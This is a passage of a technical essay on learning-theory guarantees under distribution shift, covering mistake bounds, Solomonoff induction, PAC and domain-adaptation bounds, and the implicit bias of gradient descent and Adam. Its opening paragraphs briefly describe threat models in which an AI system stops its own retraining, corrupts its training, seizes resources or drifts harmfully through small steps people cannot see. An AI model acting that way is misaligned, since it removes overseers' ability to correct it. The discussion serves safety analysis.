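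Some decisions are irreversible, and limiting the shortfall to 1,000ρ is useless when ρ is as large as everything at stake. A decision that stops the retraining counts as one mistake, but it also ends the supply of labels on which the bound depends, so nothing limits the mistakes that follow. Christiano excludes such cases by defining his low-stakes setting as one where AI systems can't quickly corrupt their training or seize resources from people. Whether a system meets that condition depends on what it can do and on its safeguards, and no theorem about learning can establish it.

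Christiano adds that a system can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes, because things could get worse in thousands of small steps that people can't understand. The labels would fail first, because nobody would recognise the steps as errors. The low-stakes argument therefore works well for a photo tagger or a spam filter, but badly for a system whose mistakes people can't undo or can't see.

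### Knowing the size of the budget

To rely on a bounded number of minor errors, one also needs to know the bound, which may be too high to be useful for large networks. Littlestone proves that the best possible mistake bound for a class is never smaller than its VC dimension. If a network can fit any labels on a million images, an adversary can therefore force a learner for that class of networks to make a million mistakes. A particular network may make far fewer mistakes on particular data, but a bound for the class would not explain why.

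Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, ask whether anyone could calculate such a bound for a language model's safe responses. They start from known results in complexity theory, which show that no algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension to within a constant factor in polynomial time, even given a complete table of every rule's output on every input. (Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size.) These results assume, as is common, that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that nobody can efficiently predict how many mistakes a model will make in producing a safe response.

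The paper's account of language models is highly idealised. The rules are possible responses, the inputs are tokens (the pieces of text a language model produces one at a time), and the table records only whether each token belongs to each response. The paper assumes that the safest response is in the class and that the learner finds out after every token whether it judged correctly. No deployed chatbot gets this feedback. The paper also treats learning from the prompt as Littlestone's optimal algorithm, but it argues that this algorithm can't run in polynomial time, and real language models do a limited amount of computation per token.

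The hardness result is also about the worst case over all tables. It rules out an efficient general method for finding the exact budget or a close approximation, but it doesn't show that the budget of any actual model is unknowable. The budget is easy to find for some classes, such as the thresholds above, where it is ten, and log₂|*H*| is always a crude upper limit.

### Solomonoff induction

Some writers have hoped for more from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable process that might be producing a sequence. Each process starts with a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive. The method does not assume that data are i.i.d. (independent draws from one distribution). Its error at each step can be measured as one minus the probability it gave to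 the correct next symbol. If the true process is deterministic, Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a limit of *K* ln 2 on the sum of these errors over the whole infinite sequence.

This works much like halving with unequal votes. In a sequence of zeros and ones, a wrong guess means that the correct symbol had a probability of at most one half, so the true process's share of the total weight at least doubles. That share starts at 2⁻ᴷ and can't exceed 1, so there can be at most *K* wrong guesses. For 1,024 equally weighted rules, the limit is ten.

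*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) extends this kind of bound to inputs with labels, and then to Bayesian learning on neural networks. Its motivating case is a classifier that learns from outdoor pictures of animals and is then given indoor ones. The learner's total error is at most that of any good network, plus a tolerance, plus a penalty that grows with the rarity of networks that closely match the good one on all inputs. If those networks fill one part in 2³⁰ of the allowed parameter space, the penalty is 30 bits. The bound covers distribution shift because it assumes nothing about how the inputs arise. But the learner in the theorem updates on every label, for indoor as well as outdoor pictures, so the result doesn't apply to a network that is trained on outdoor pictures and then frozen.

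The timing problem also remains. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, note that the method is too general to allow useful statements about its accuracy at any particular moment. They prove bounds on future errors given the data so far, which can be much lower than the bound on total errors. Suppose the sequence repeats one random-looking colour image of 512 by 512 pixels forever. The total bound is about 6.3 million errors, the number of bits in the image, but after a single showing the bound on future errors is a small constant. However, this bound depends on how much information about the true process is still missing from the data. A process that shows the same image a million times and then changes to another produces the same data up to the change, so an observer cannot tell before then which bound on future errors applies.

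The LessWrong wiki entry *Distributional Shifts* (2022) concludes that the worry behind the i.i.d. assumption remains when the assumption is dropped. A harmful hypothesis can make the same predictions as a harmless one until a wrong answer would be catastrophic, so the data never shift weight from one to the other before then. The preference for short programs helps somewhat. A program that follows the intended rule for exactly a million pictures and then reverses it usually has to specify that number, which takes around 20 bits and cuts its starting weight by a factor of about a million. But this helps only if the intended rule is short. A shortcut like "green means cow" may well be shorter than any description of a cow's shape, in which case it starts with more weight and keeps it until a conflicting example arrives.

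Real systems only approximate the ideal predictor, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that even a small approximation error can greatly weaken the bound. If a model's expected loss over a whole sequence is within η bits of the lowest possible, its total squared error in an environment of complexity *K* can still be of order *K* + η2ᴷ, compared with order *K* for the ideal predictor. Li and Teng prove this by replacing the ideal predictor's forecasts after some rare opening with coin tosses. If the opening has probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and η is 0.01, the altered predictor can toss coins for 10,485 symbols in a row. This adds almost nothing to the expected loss in training because the opening is so rare, but in an environment that always starts with that opening, all 10,485 forecasts are no better than chance.

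This proves that such predictors exist but doesn't show that training produces them. Li and Teng also find that the extra error is only of order η when averaged over environments in their training proportions. If the proportions change so that no environment becomes more than *C* times as common as before, their bound is of order log *C* + *C*η. A mild change therefore adds little error, but if a one-in-a-million environment becomes the only one, *C* is a million and the second term grows to a million times η.

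## Guarantees for random samples, and what a change of distribution does to them

A frozen model receives no corrections, so a mistake bound doesn't limit its errors in use. The usual guarantee for such a model comes from *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct"), a framework that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. It assumes that examples are drawn at random rather than chosen by an adversary. *Perceptron, Winnow, and PAC Learning* (Servedio, 2002) describes a learner that receives labelled examples from one fixed distribution *D* and has to find a rule that closely approximates the target under the same *D*. A rule's *error* is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from *D*. "Approximately correct" means that the error is at most ε, and "probably" means that the learner achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of its training examples.

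### The guarantee for a finite class

Suppose the hypothesis class *H* is finite and contains the target, and the learner returns any rule that fits all *m* training examples.

1. A rule with error above ε gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε. It therefore fits *m* independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ε*m*).
2. There are at most |*H*| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |*H*|e^(−ε*m*).
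3. This probability is at most δ once *m* is at least (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every rule left in the version space has error at most ε. The proof doesn't depend on which of these rules the learner picks, so it also covers learners that tend to pick shortcuts.

Now suppose that conflicting pictures make up 1 in 1,000 training cases, in clear weather, so that shape always gives the right label. Classifying by background then has an error of 0.1%. A sample of 1,000 pictures has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no conflicting pictures, in which case the shortcut fits the sample as well as the intended rule does. For a class with only these two rules and δ = 5%, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.37% after 1,000 examples, and the shortcut's 0.1% error is well within that bound.

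A larger sample can exclude the shortcut. If the class contains only two rules, about 3,700 examples bring ε down to 0.1%, and with slightly more the theorem excludes the shortcut. If the class contains all sixteen rules on shape and background, some wrong rules err only on cows on sand. Excluding them takes about 11,500 examples if cows on sand make up half of the conflicting pictures. A PAC guarantee can therefore identify the intended rule if the class is small and every wrong rule errs often enough in training.

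Large networks don't meet the first condition. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power 32 million possible settings, and the formula requires about 22 billion examples to reach an error of 0.1%. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that bounds of this general kind can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly. A flexible class also contains rules that follow the background everywhere except on the conflicting pictures in the training set. One cow on sand eliminates the plain shortcut, but not the shortcut that memorises that picture as an exception. The error of that second rule on new pictures is still close to 0.1%.

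For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces ln|*H*| in the bound, and a class is learnable from random samples exactly when that dimension is finite. Thresholds are learnable in this sense, even though an adversary can force a learner to make unlimited mistakes on them. A learner can put its threshold at the lowest cow reading in the sample, so that it errs only on readings between the true threshold and its own. The probability of a reading in that gap can exceed ε only if all *m* examples missed the gap, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. About 300 examples are therefore enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

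Textbooks call these results "distribution-free" because they hold for every distribution *D*, but they still require *D* to be the same in training and in use.

### Turning mistakes into an error rate

A mistake bound can be converted into a PAC guarantee. Littlestone (1989), in *From On-Line to Batch Learning*, runs the online learner on random examples, collects the rules it uses, and picks the one that does best on further examples. Gretta and Price (2023), in *An Improved Online Reduction from PAC Learning to Mistake-Bounded Learning*, analyse a simpler method from 1987, called LongSurvivor. It keeps the learner's current rule until that rule makes a mistake, and returns the first rule that survives *k* = ln(*M*/δ)/ε examples in a row, where *M* is the mistake bound. A rule with error above ε survives that long with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is at most δ/*M*. The learner goes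 through at most *M* such rules, so the method returns one of them with probability at most δ. It never needs more than (*M* + 1)*k* examples, and Gretta and Price prove that on the order of *M*/ε examples are usually enough.

The perceptron with shape *y* and background 3*y* had a mistake bound of 10 on streams that mix ordinary and conflicting pictures. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, *k* is 530. The first picture is almost always an ordinary one and moves the weights to (1, 3), a shortcut that relies on the background. With probability 0.999⁵³⁰, or 59%, the next 530 pictures include no conflicting one, and LongSurvivor returns the shortcut. The guarantee still holds, because the shortcut's error is 0.1%, well below the permitted 1%. If the user sets ε to 0.05%, *k* rises to about 10,600, and the shortcut survives about once in 40,000 runs.

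Efficiency can also depend on the distribution. Servedio notes that the perceptron is not an efficient PAC learner for linear rules on the unit sphere, because some distributions put most of their weight close to the boundary, where margins are tiny. It is efficient when the examples are spread uniformly over the sphere.

Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm*, use a conversion from mistake counts to a bound on the probability of error. The learner trains on the first *r* of *m* training examples, with *r* chosen at random from 0 to *m*, and then classifies a new example. Its probability of error is at most the expected number of mistakes on *m* + 1 examples, divided by *m* + 1. The proof relies on the assumption that the new example and training example *r* + 1 are independent draws from the same distribution, which makes the learner as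 likely to get one wrong as the other.

For a perceptron trained on 1,000 pictures, the expected number of mistakes in 1,001 pictures is about 1.63, which gives an error rate of 0.16%. If the new picture instead comes from a place where half of all pictures conflict, it is no longer interchangeable with a training picture, and the same procedure is wrong about 32% of the time.

Freund and Schapire's algorithm, the *voted perceptron*, keeps every weight vector the perceptron produces and gives each one votes according to how long it lasts before its next mistake. They reason that a rule that lasts longer is probably better, and in their tests on handwritten digits, voting beat the usual perceptron when training time was short. But how long a rule lasts depends on its error on the training distribution. Suppose the first conflicting picture is number 700 of 1,000. It corrects the weights from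 (1, 3) to (2, 0), so the ordinary perceptron ends with the intended rule. In the voted version, the shortcut has 699 votes and the intended rule has 301, so the vote gets every conflicting picture wrong. After one pass through 1,000 pictures, the ordinary perceptron relies on the background with probability 37%, and the voted one with probability 61%.

Mohri's lecture slides *Online Learning Basics* list a fixed distribution and independent draws among the assumptions of PAC learning but not of online learning. Converting a mistake bound into an error rate for a frozen rule therefore requires assuming again that the distribution stays fixed.

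### When rare pictures become common

A PAC guarantee still bounds the model's error after some changes of distribution. Suppose each picture keeps the same correct label, and no event is more than *c* times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one. Mislabelling a picture is an event, so the model's error rate grows at most *c*-fold.

If half of all later pictures conflict, up from 1 in 1,000, *c* is 500. The shortcut's error reaches the limit of 500 × 0.1% = 50%, because all of its errors fall on the pictures that became 500 times as common. Another model classifies by shape but mislabels 0.1% of pictures, all of them ordinary ones with motion blur. Ordinary pictures fall from 99.9% of the total to 50%, so this model's error drops to about 0.05%. Both models score 99.9% on held-back pictures, but after the change the shortcut makes about 1,000 times as many errors as the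 shape model.

To keep the error after this shift below 1%, the error on the training distribution has to be below 0.002%. For the sixteen rules and δ = 5%, the bound shows that about 288,000 examples are enough, compared with 577 if the distribution stays the same.

No amount of data is enough if the new pictures include some that training could never produce. An event whose probability rises from zero to a positive number has not become *c* times as likely for any finite *c*, so the bound puts no limit on the error. If the relation between input and label is smooth, nearby training pictures carry some information about the new ones, but smoothness cannot always make up for poor coverage. For regression with noisy outcomes, *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) uses an exponent γ to describe how well the training inputs cover the new ones,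 and proves that when γ is below 1, no number of bounded derivatives makes up for poor coverage. In a range of cases, the best achievable error with *n* examples shrinks like *n*^(−γ), up to a logarithmic factor. If γ is 0.1, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data.

### A bound that uses unlabelled pictures

The factor *c* depends on every possible event, including many that no rule in the class would ever get wrong. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, restrict attention to events that matter for the class. They call the training distribution the source and the new one the target, and prove for every rule *h* in the class that

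target error of *h* ≤ source error of *h* + ½*d* + λ.

Here *d* is the *HΔH-divergence*. Each pair of rules in the class disagrees on some set of inputs, and the probability of that set can differ between the two distributions. The divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class achieves.

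The proof compares *h* with the rule *h*\* that achieves λ. If *h* is wrong on an input, either *h*\* is wrong too or the two disagree. So the target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h*\* plus their disagreement rate on the target. By the definition of *d*, this rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½*d*. The two can disagree on the source only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

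When the class contains only the intended rule and the shortcut, the two rules disagree on the conflicting pictures. These rise from 0.001 of all pictures to 0.5 when the distribution changes, so half the divergence is 0.499. λ is 0 because the intended rule makes no errors under either distribution. The table also includes the foggy pictures, where shape is right 80% of the time under both distributions, while the background goes from being right 90% of the time to 10%.

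| Rule | Source error | ½*d* | λ | Bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, clear weather | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shape, clear weather | 0 | 0.499 | 0 | 0.499 | 0 |
| Background, fog | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.9 |
| Shape, fog | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.4 | 1.08 | 0.2 |

In the first row, the bound is exact, and having a perfect rule in the class does not lower it. λ = 0 means that the class contains such a rule, but training may not have found it. In the second row, the model makes no errors, yet the bound is almost the same. Computing the bound for a trained model therefore reveals almost nothing about which of the two rules the model follows.

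The divergence is useful in practice because estimating it takes no labels. Running both rules on unlabelled photographs from the new place gives the rate at which they disagree. For a whole class, Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell source pictures from target pictures, since its error gives the closely related divergence for a single class of rules. A jump in disagreement from 0.1% to 50% is a good reason to collect labels or let the model abstain, although it doesn't establish which rule is right.

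For richer classes, the divergence tends towards its maximum of 2. If two rules in the class disagree on every beach photograph and on no pasture photograph, then moving from pastures to beaches makes ½*d* equal to 1, and the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 100%. For the class of all functions a large network can compute, this is likely whenever the two places look different.

Unlabelled pictures can't give λ either, because it includes an error on the target. Later researchers have mostly changed how they measure the distance between distributions. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) compares bounds published from 2006 to 2025 that use several such measures, and many of them still contain λ. That paper explains that λ implicitly includes any change in the labels themselves. Han Zhao and colleagues made this explicit in 2019 with a bound that replaces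 λ with the average difference between the source's labelling and the target's. But *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that this difference is undefined for inputs that don't occur in the source, such as cows on sand, so the term can take any value for them.

### Data that no algorithm can tell apart

These bounds apply to any rule in the class, however the algorithm chooses it. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that a better algorithm can't in general overcome a change of distribution, however many labelled examples it gets from the source and unlabelled ones from the target. The paper considers three assumptions: the divergence is small, λ is small, and each input keeps the same label probabilities in both places, which is known as *covariate shift*. The first two together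 are enough for learning, but covariate shift plus only one of them is not.

The animal pictures show why the guarantee needs a small divergence. Suppose training includes no conflicting pictures and all later pictures conflict. In one possible world the right labels follow shape, and in another they follow the background because the designers wanted to sort landscapes. The labelled training pictures and the unlabelled later ones are identical in the two worlds. Each answer the learner gives on a later picture is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and in at least one world it gets half or more of the pictures wrong. This happens even though, in each world, the labelling rule is the same for training and later pictures and the class contains a perfect rule. The theorem covers more general classes, including thresholds. However many examples the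 learner receives, some labelling that meets the assumptions gives it a target error of at least one half, with probability at least one half.

Ben-David and colleagues prove the other theorem, in which λ is large, by interleaving the two distributions. For example, the training readings might be the odd numbers from 1 to 999, all from camels, and the later readings the even numbers from 2 to 1,000, all from cows. Two threshold rules disagree on an interval, and every interval contains almost equal shares of the odd and the even numbers, so ½*d* is 0.002. No reading changes its label, since none occurs in both sets. But a threshold rule that fits the training data calls at least 99.8% of the later animals camels, and λ is 0.998. The learner can't avoid this problem by choosing a different rule, because the even readings could equally have come from camels.

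The theorems concern the worst case, and nobody expects real labels to alternate like this. They show that the covariate shift assumption, which much of the literature relies on, is not enough by itself to give a guarantee. The problem remains even if training could in principle produce every later input. According to the paper, giving the missing points a very small probability in training leaves its examples essentially unchanged, because a sample of realistic size would still miss them.

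A popular remedy is to re-weight the training examples until they resemble the target. In the 1-in-1,000 example, this would count each conflicting picture 500 times, but it would not help the 37% of samples that contain none. Ben-David and colleagues construct a case, given here with illustrative numbers, in which re-weighting can also do harm. Training readings are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the animals are cows except between 70 and 90, where they are camels. The learner can only output rules that answer "cow" below some threshold and "camel" above it. Ordinary training picks a threshold of 70, which gives the fewest training errors, and so answers "camel" for readings above 90. All later readings lie between 90 and 100. Re-weighting makes the learner focus on that range and answer "cow" there. This cuts the error from 100% to 0 if the later animals are cows, but raises it from 0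 to 100% if they are camels. The learner's data are the same in both cases. The camel case as described violates the covariate shift assumption, but the paper restores it by interleaving the training and later readings above 90.

Unlabelled target data can still help. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, find that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the target, and the learner needs only as many labels as in ordinary learning.

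The impossibility theorems also assume that the learner gets no labels from the new place, and a few labels can make a large difference. If half of the new pictures conflict, the chance that ten labelled ones include no conflicting picture is 1 in 1,024. Getting the chance that low with pictures from the old place takes about 6,900 labels. *A theory of learning from different domains* analyses learners that use labels from both places and minimise a weighted average of the two errors, with weight α on the error in the new place. This average differs from the error in the new place by at most (1 − α)(½*d* + λ), so the distance between the places matters less as α grows. With α = 0.9, the shortcut's weighted error is 45%, while the intended rule's is still zero.

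In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026) observe that bounds based on the distance between distributions rarely guarantee high accuracy on the target. They assume instead that some unknown projection onto features connects the source and target distributions. Under this assumption, a learner needs far fewer target examples.

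## Which separator gradient descent approaches, and how slowly

The bounds for random samples hold for any rule an algorithm returns that fits the sample. For gradient descent on separable data, a theorem identifies the rule that training would approach if it continued forever.

Gradient descent needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the current weights fit the data and that changes smoothly as the weights change. An example's score is *y*(*w*·*x*), as it was for the perceptron. Its *exponential loss* is e^(−score) and its *logistic loss* is ln(1 + e^(−score)). The logistic loss is the two-class form of cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Both losses shrink as the score rises but never reach zero, so gradient descent keeps adjusting the weights even after they classify every example correctly, whereas a perceptron stops changing after its last mistake.

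On separable data, neither loss reaches its minimum at any finite weights. If *u* is a separator, moving a little way along *u* from any *w* raises every score and so lowers the loss, which means the gradient is never zero. With small enough steps, gradient descent brings the gradient ever closer to zero, but only because every score, and with it the length of *w*, grows without limit. The classifier's answers depend on the direction of *w*, not its length, so the remaining question is whether that direction converges, and to what.

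### The direction that training approaches

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction converges to that of the max-margin separator. After *t* steps, the weights are

*w*(*t*) = *ŵ* ln *t* + *ρ*(*t*),

where *ŵ* is the shortest vector that scores every training example at least 1. This vector points in the max-margin direction, because a lowest score of 1 puts the nearest example at a distance of 1/|*ŵ*| from the boundary. The remainder *ρ*(*t*) grows no faster than ln ln *t*, and for almost all datasets it stays bounded. The theorem holds for every separable dataset, every starting point and any constant learning rate that is small enough.

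The examples nearest the boundary determine the direction because they come to dominate the gradient. Under exponential loss, each example pulls the weights towards *yx* with strength e^(−score). Suppose the direction has almost settled, and one example lies 1.5 times as far from the boundary as the nearest one. When the nearest example scores 10, the other scores 15 and pulls about 148 times less strongly. When they score 20 and 30, it pulls about 22,000 times less strongly, so nearly all further movement comes from the nearest examples, which are called *support vectors*. Since the weights grow without limit, this movement eventually outweighs the starting weights and the other examples' contributions. The limiting direction is then a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, and a separator of that form has the largest margin.

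Unlike the perceptron, gradient descent on these losses approaches the same separator from any starting point, which isn't always an advantage. On the earlier data with a background three times as large as the shape, a perceptron that starts from the intended rule keeps it, but gradient descent moves towards (1, 3), the max-margin separator, which relies on the background.

The separator that gradient descent approaches depends on the loss. Soudry and colleagues note that follow-up work found that gradient descent does not converge to the max-margin separator for losses whose tails shrink only polynomially. With squared loss, which has a finite minimum, the solution also depends on the starting weights.

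### A logarithmic rate

For almost every dataset, the distance between the current direction and its limit shrinks like 1/ln *t*, while the loss shrinks like 1/*t*. Halving the error in direction therefore requires squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million, and halving it again requires a trillion. Soudry and colleagues give an example showing that these rates can't be improved in general, apart from factors of ln ln *t*.

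Developers often stop training when the loss on held-back data starts to rise, which can cut this process short. If the max-margin separator gets even one held-back example wrong, the held-back logistic loss eventually grows like ln *t*, because the growing weights make that wrong answer more and more confident. The share of wrong answers may be falling at the same time. Soudry and colleagues saw this pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs (passes through the data) 50 and 4,000, the held-back loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the share of wrong answers fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The theorem doesn't cover that network, because it applies only to linear models and a few special cases, such as training a single layer after the network's units have stopped switching on and off.

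### Four kinds of picture

Nagarajan and colleagues work out how the slow rate hurts a model on a task with four kinds of picture. The core feature, shape, equals *y*. The spurious feature, background, equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. If *c* is the weight on shape and *b* the weight on background, an ordinary picture scores *c* + *b* and a conflicting one scores *c* − *b*.

The max-margin separator puts no weight on the background here. Both scores must be at least 1, and adding the two conditions gives *c* ≥ 1, so the shortest possible weight vector is (1, 0). This holds for any *p* below 1, because the margin depends on which examples occur, not how often. A perceptron that starts from zero also reaches this direction after two mistakes.

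Gradient descent approaches the same direction but never reaches it. When the steps are very small and the loss is exponential, its path has an exact formula, where *t* is now the number of steps times the learning rate.

1. The average loss is *p*e^(−(*c*+*b*)) + (1 − *p*)e^(−(*c*−*b*)). So *c* grows at the rate *p*e^(−(*c*+*b*)) + (1 − *p*)e^(−(*c*−*b*)), and *b* grows at the same rate with a minus sign between the two terms.
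2. Adding and subtracting these rates separates the two scores. The ordinary score *A* = *c* + *b* grows at the rate 2*p*e^(−*A*), and the conflicting score *B* = *c* − *b* grows at the rate 2(1 − *p*)e^(−*B*).
3. Starting from zero, the solutions are *A* = ln(1 + 2*pt*) and *B* = ln(1 + 2(1 − *p*)*t*).
4. The weight *c* is half the sum of *A* and *B*, and *b* is half their difference. As *t* grows, *b* approaches ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), while *c* keeps growing like ln *t*.

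If nine pictures in ten are ordinary (*p* = 0.9), the background weight converges to ½ ln 9 = ln 3, about 1.10, and the shape weight grows like ln(0.6*t*).

| *t* | Training loss | Shape weight *c* | Background weight *b* | *b*/*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.081 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.0097 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
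| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The background weight never shrinks. It grows fastest at the start, when every picture pulls equally hard and the average pull is 1 on the shape weight and 0.8 on the background weight. It levels off once each conflicting picture pulls nine times as hard as an ordinary one, because conflicting pictures are nine times rarer. After that, the background matters less only because the shape weight keeps growing.

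When the background is as strong as it was in training, every conflicting picture has a positive score from the first step onwards, so the frozen model would still get every picture right if the herds traded places. But suppose the later photographs also have more vivid backgrounds, so that the background feature is *k* times as strong. A conflicting picture then scores *c* − *kb*, which is positive only when ln(0.6*t*) exceeds *k* ln 3, that is, when *t* exceeds 3ᵏ/0.6. This happens when *t* is about 400 for *k* = 5 and about 98,000 for *k* = 10. At a learning rate of 0.001, which Nagarajan and colleagues used in a simulation of this task with logistic loss, those times correspond to about 400,000 and 98 million steps. Training takes longer still if conflicting pictures are rarer. If they make up 1% of training pictures instead of 10%, the score for *k* = 5 doesn't become positive until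 *t* is about 490,000.

A model trained until *t* = 10,000 has a training loss of 0.0001 and classifies every training picture correctly. It gets conflicting pictures right when the background is five times as strong, but gets all of them wrong when the background is ten times as strong. Testing on held-back pictures from the training distribution can't reveal this failure.

### When frequency alone changes the rule

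Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider class of tasks. The core features can be many, as long as they separate the data by themselves and have the same distribution among ordinary and conflicting examples. The background has two possible values and, for a given label, is independent of the core features. The background's contribution to the score, divided by that of the core features, is then at least of the order

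ln[(1 + *p*)/(1 + √(*p*(1 − *p*)))] / ln *t*

and at most of the order

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] / ln *t*,

up to constants that depend on the data. When *p* is one half, both numerators are zero and the problem disappears. Both grow with *p*, and the upper one grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. The lower bound adds the most to the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, whose general rate left open whether convergence might be much faster on data like these. For any *p* above one half, it can't be.

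Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect a *statistical skew* because it comes from how often each kind of example appears. They tested for it in neural networks by changing only those frequencies. They made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed with it in the other. The two copies together formed the control set. For the skewed set, they duplicated the agreeing images until there were ten for every disagreeing one.

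Duplicates add no new constraints, so both sets have exactly the same version space and, for a linear model, the same max-margin separator. But networks trained on the skewed set lost more accuracy when the spurious feature changed in strength and in its relation to the label. This happened with a fully connected network on handwritten digits, where the spurious feature was an extra image channel with all its pixels on or all off, and with a ResNet (a standard deep image network) on CIFAR-10, where it was a coloured line. The CIFAR-10 sets contained only 5,000 distinct images, which kept overall accuracy low. A theorem about which rules fit the data, or about where training ends, gives the same result for both sets, so it can't explain why the networks relied on the spurious feature to different degrees.

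A faster algorithm reduces the effect in the linear case. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) lists methods that close the gap to the largest margin at a rate of 1/*t* (normalised gradient descent) or ln *t*/*t*² (an accelerated method), compared with 1/ln *t* for ordinary gradient descent. One way to normalise is to divide each gradient by the current loss, so that the steps stop shrinking. In the task with four kinds of picture, the shape weight *c* then equals *t*, and a background ten times as strong stops causing errors at *t* = 11 instead of 98,000. This works without knowing which feature is the background, but it helps only because the max-margin separator in this task ignores the background. In tasks where that separator relies on the background, a faster method reaches the shortcut sooner.

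### Other optimisers, other limits

Adam, a widely used optimiser for neural networks, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. Soudry and colleagues found in a small experiment that Adam, unlike gradient descent, did not converge to the max-margin separator even after two million epochs.

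Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam's *max-norm margin* approaches the largest possible value. This margin is the lowest score divided by the largest single weight in *w*, whereas the ordinary margin divides by the Euclidean length of *w*. Giving many features that same largest weight therefore doesn't increase the divisor. They assume that Adam uses the whole dataset at every step, that the learning rate decays to zero but not too quickly, and that Adam omits a small constant found in its standard version. If the learning rate shrinks like 1/√*t*, the gap between the margin and its largest possible value shrinks at least as fast as *t*^(−1/4), which is far faster than 1/ln *t*. In the task with four kinds of picture, the rule with the largest max-norm margin also ignores the background, so Adam has the better guarantee there.

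On other data, the two optimisers approach different rules. A third method, coordinate descent, changes one weight at a time and underlies the AdaBoost algorithm. Soudry and colleagues cite earlier proofs that coordinate descent with small steps maximises a margin calculated by dividing by the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose no training pictures conflict and each has three measurements. In the first dataset below, shape is *y* and two background features are 0.6*y* each. In the second, two shape features are 0.6*y* each and the background is *y*. The last column gives the score of every picture after the herds trade places.

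| Dataset | Method | Direction of the weights | Score after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shape feature, two backgrounds | Gradient descent | (1, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.28, right |
| | Adam | (1, 1, 1) | −0.2, wrong |
| | Coordinate descent | (1, 0, 0) | 1, right |
| Two shape features, one background | Gradient descent | (0.6, 0.6, 1) | −0.28, wrong |
| | Adam | (1, 1, 1) | 0.2, right |
| | Coordinate descent | (0, 0, 1) | −1, wrong |

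Each method starts from zero and fits the training data perfectly, but none of them is right on both datasets after the move. Adam does well when many weak features carry the intended rule and badly when they carry the shortcut. Choosing an optimiser for the separator it approaches therefore requires the same kind of knowledge about the features as choosing their scale.

Zhang and colleagues leave out a small constant, ε, that changes which separator Adam approaches. Standard Adam adds ε, often 10⁻⁸, to the quantity it divides by, to avoid dividing by almost zero. Once the gradients fall far below ε, Adam divides every weight's step by nearly the same number and moves like gradient descent. Earlier work had proved that, with any positive ε, Adam converges to the ordinary max-margin separator.

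Fan and Szepesvári show how both limits can describe a single run. If the learning rate shrinks like *t*^(−*a*), with *a* between 1/3 and 1, Adam's steps start to resemble gradient descent's after a number of steps of order (ln(1/ε))^(1/(1−*a*)). At that point, the classifier still has nearly the largest max-norm margin. If the two limits differ, moving a fixed fraction of the way from one to the other takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. This is slow because the weights have already reached a length of order ln(1/ε), and from then on they move only logarithmically, as in gradient descent. In experiments on eight synthetic datasets with ε as small as 10⁻¹¹, Adam's steps had come within about 6% of the gradient direction while 83% of the gap in ordinary margin remained. A training run of realistic length may therefore stop much closer to the max-norm separator than to the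 ordinary max-margin separator that the theorem for positive ε gives as the limit. Fan and Szepesvári add that the late change can improve or reduce accuracy on new data, long after the training error has reached zero.

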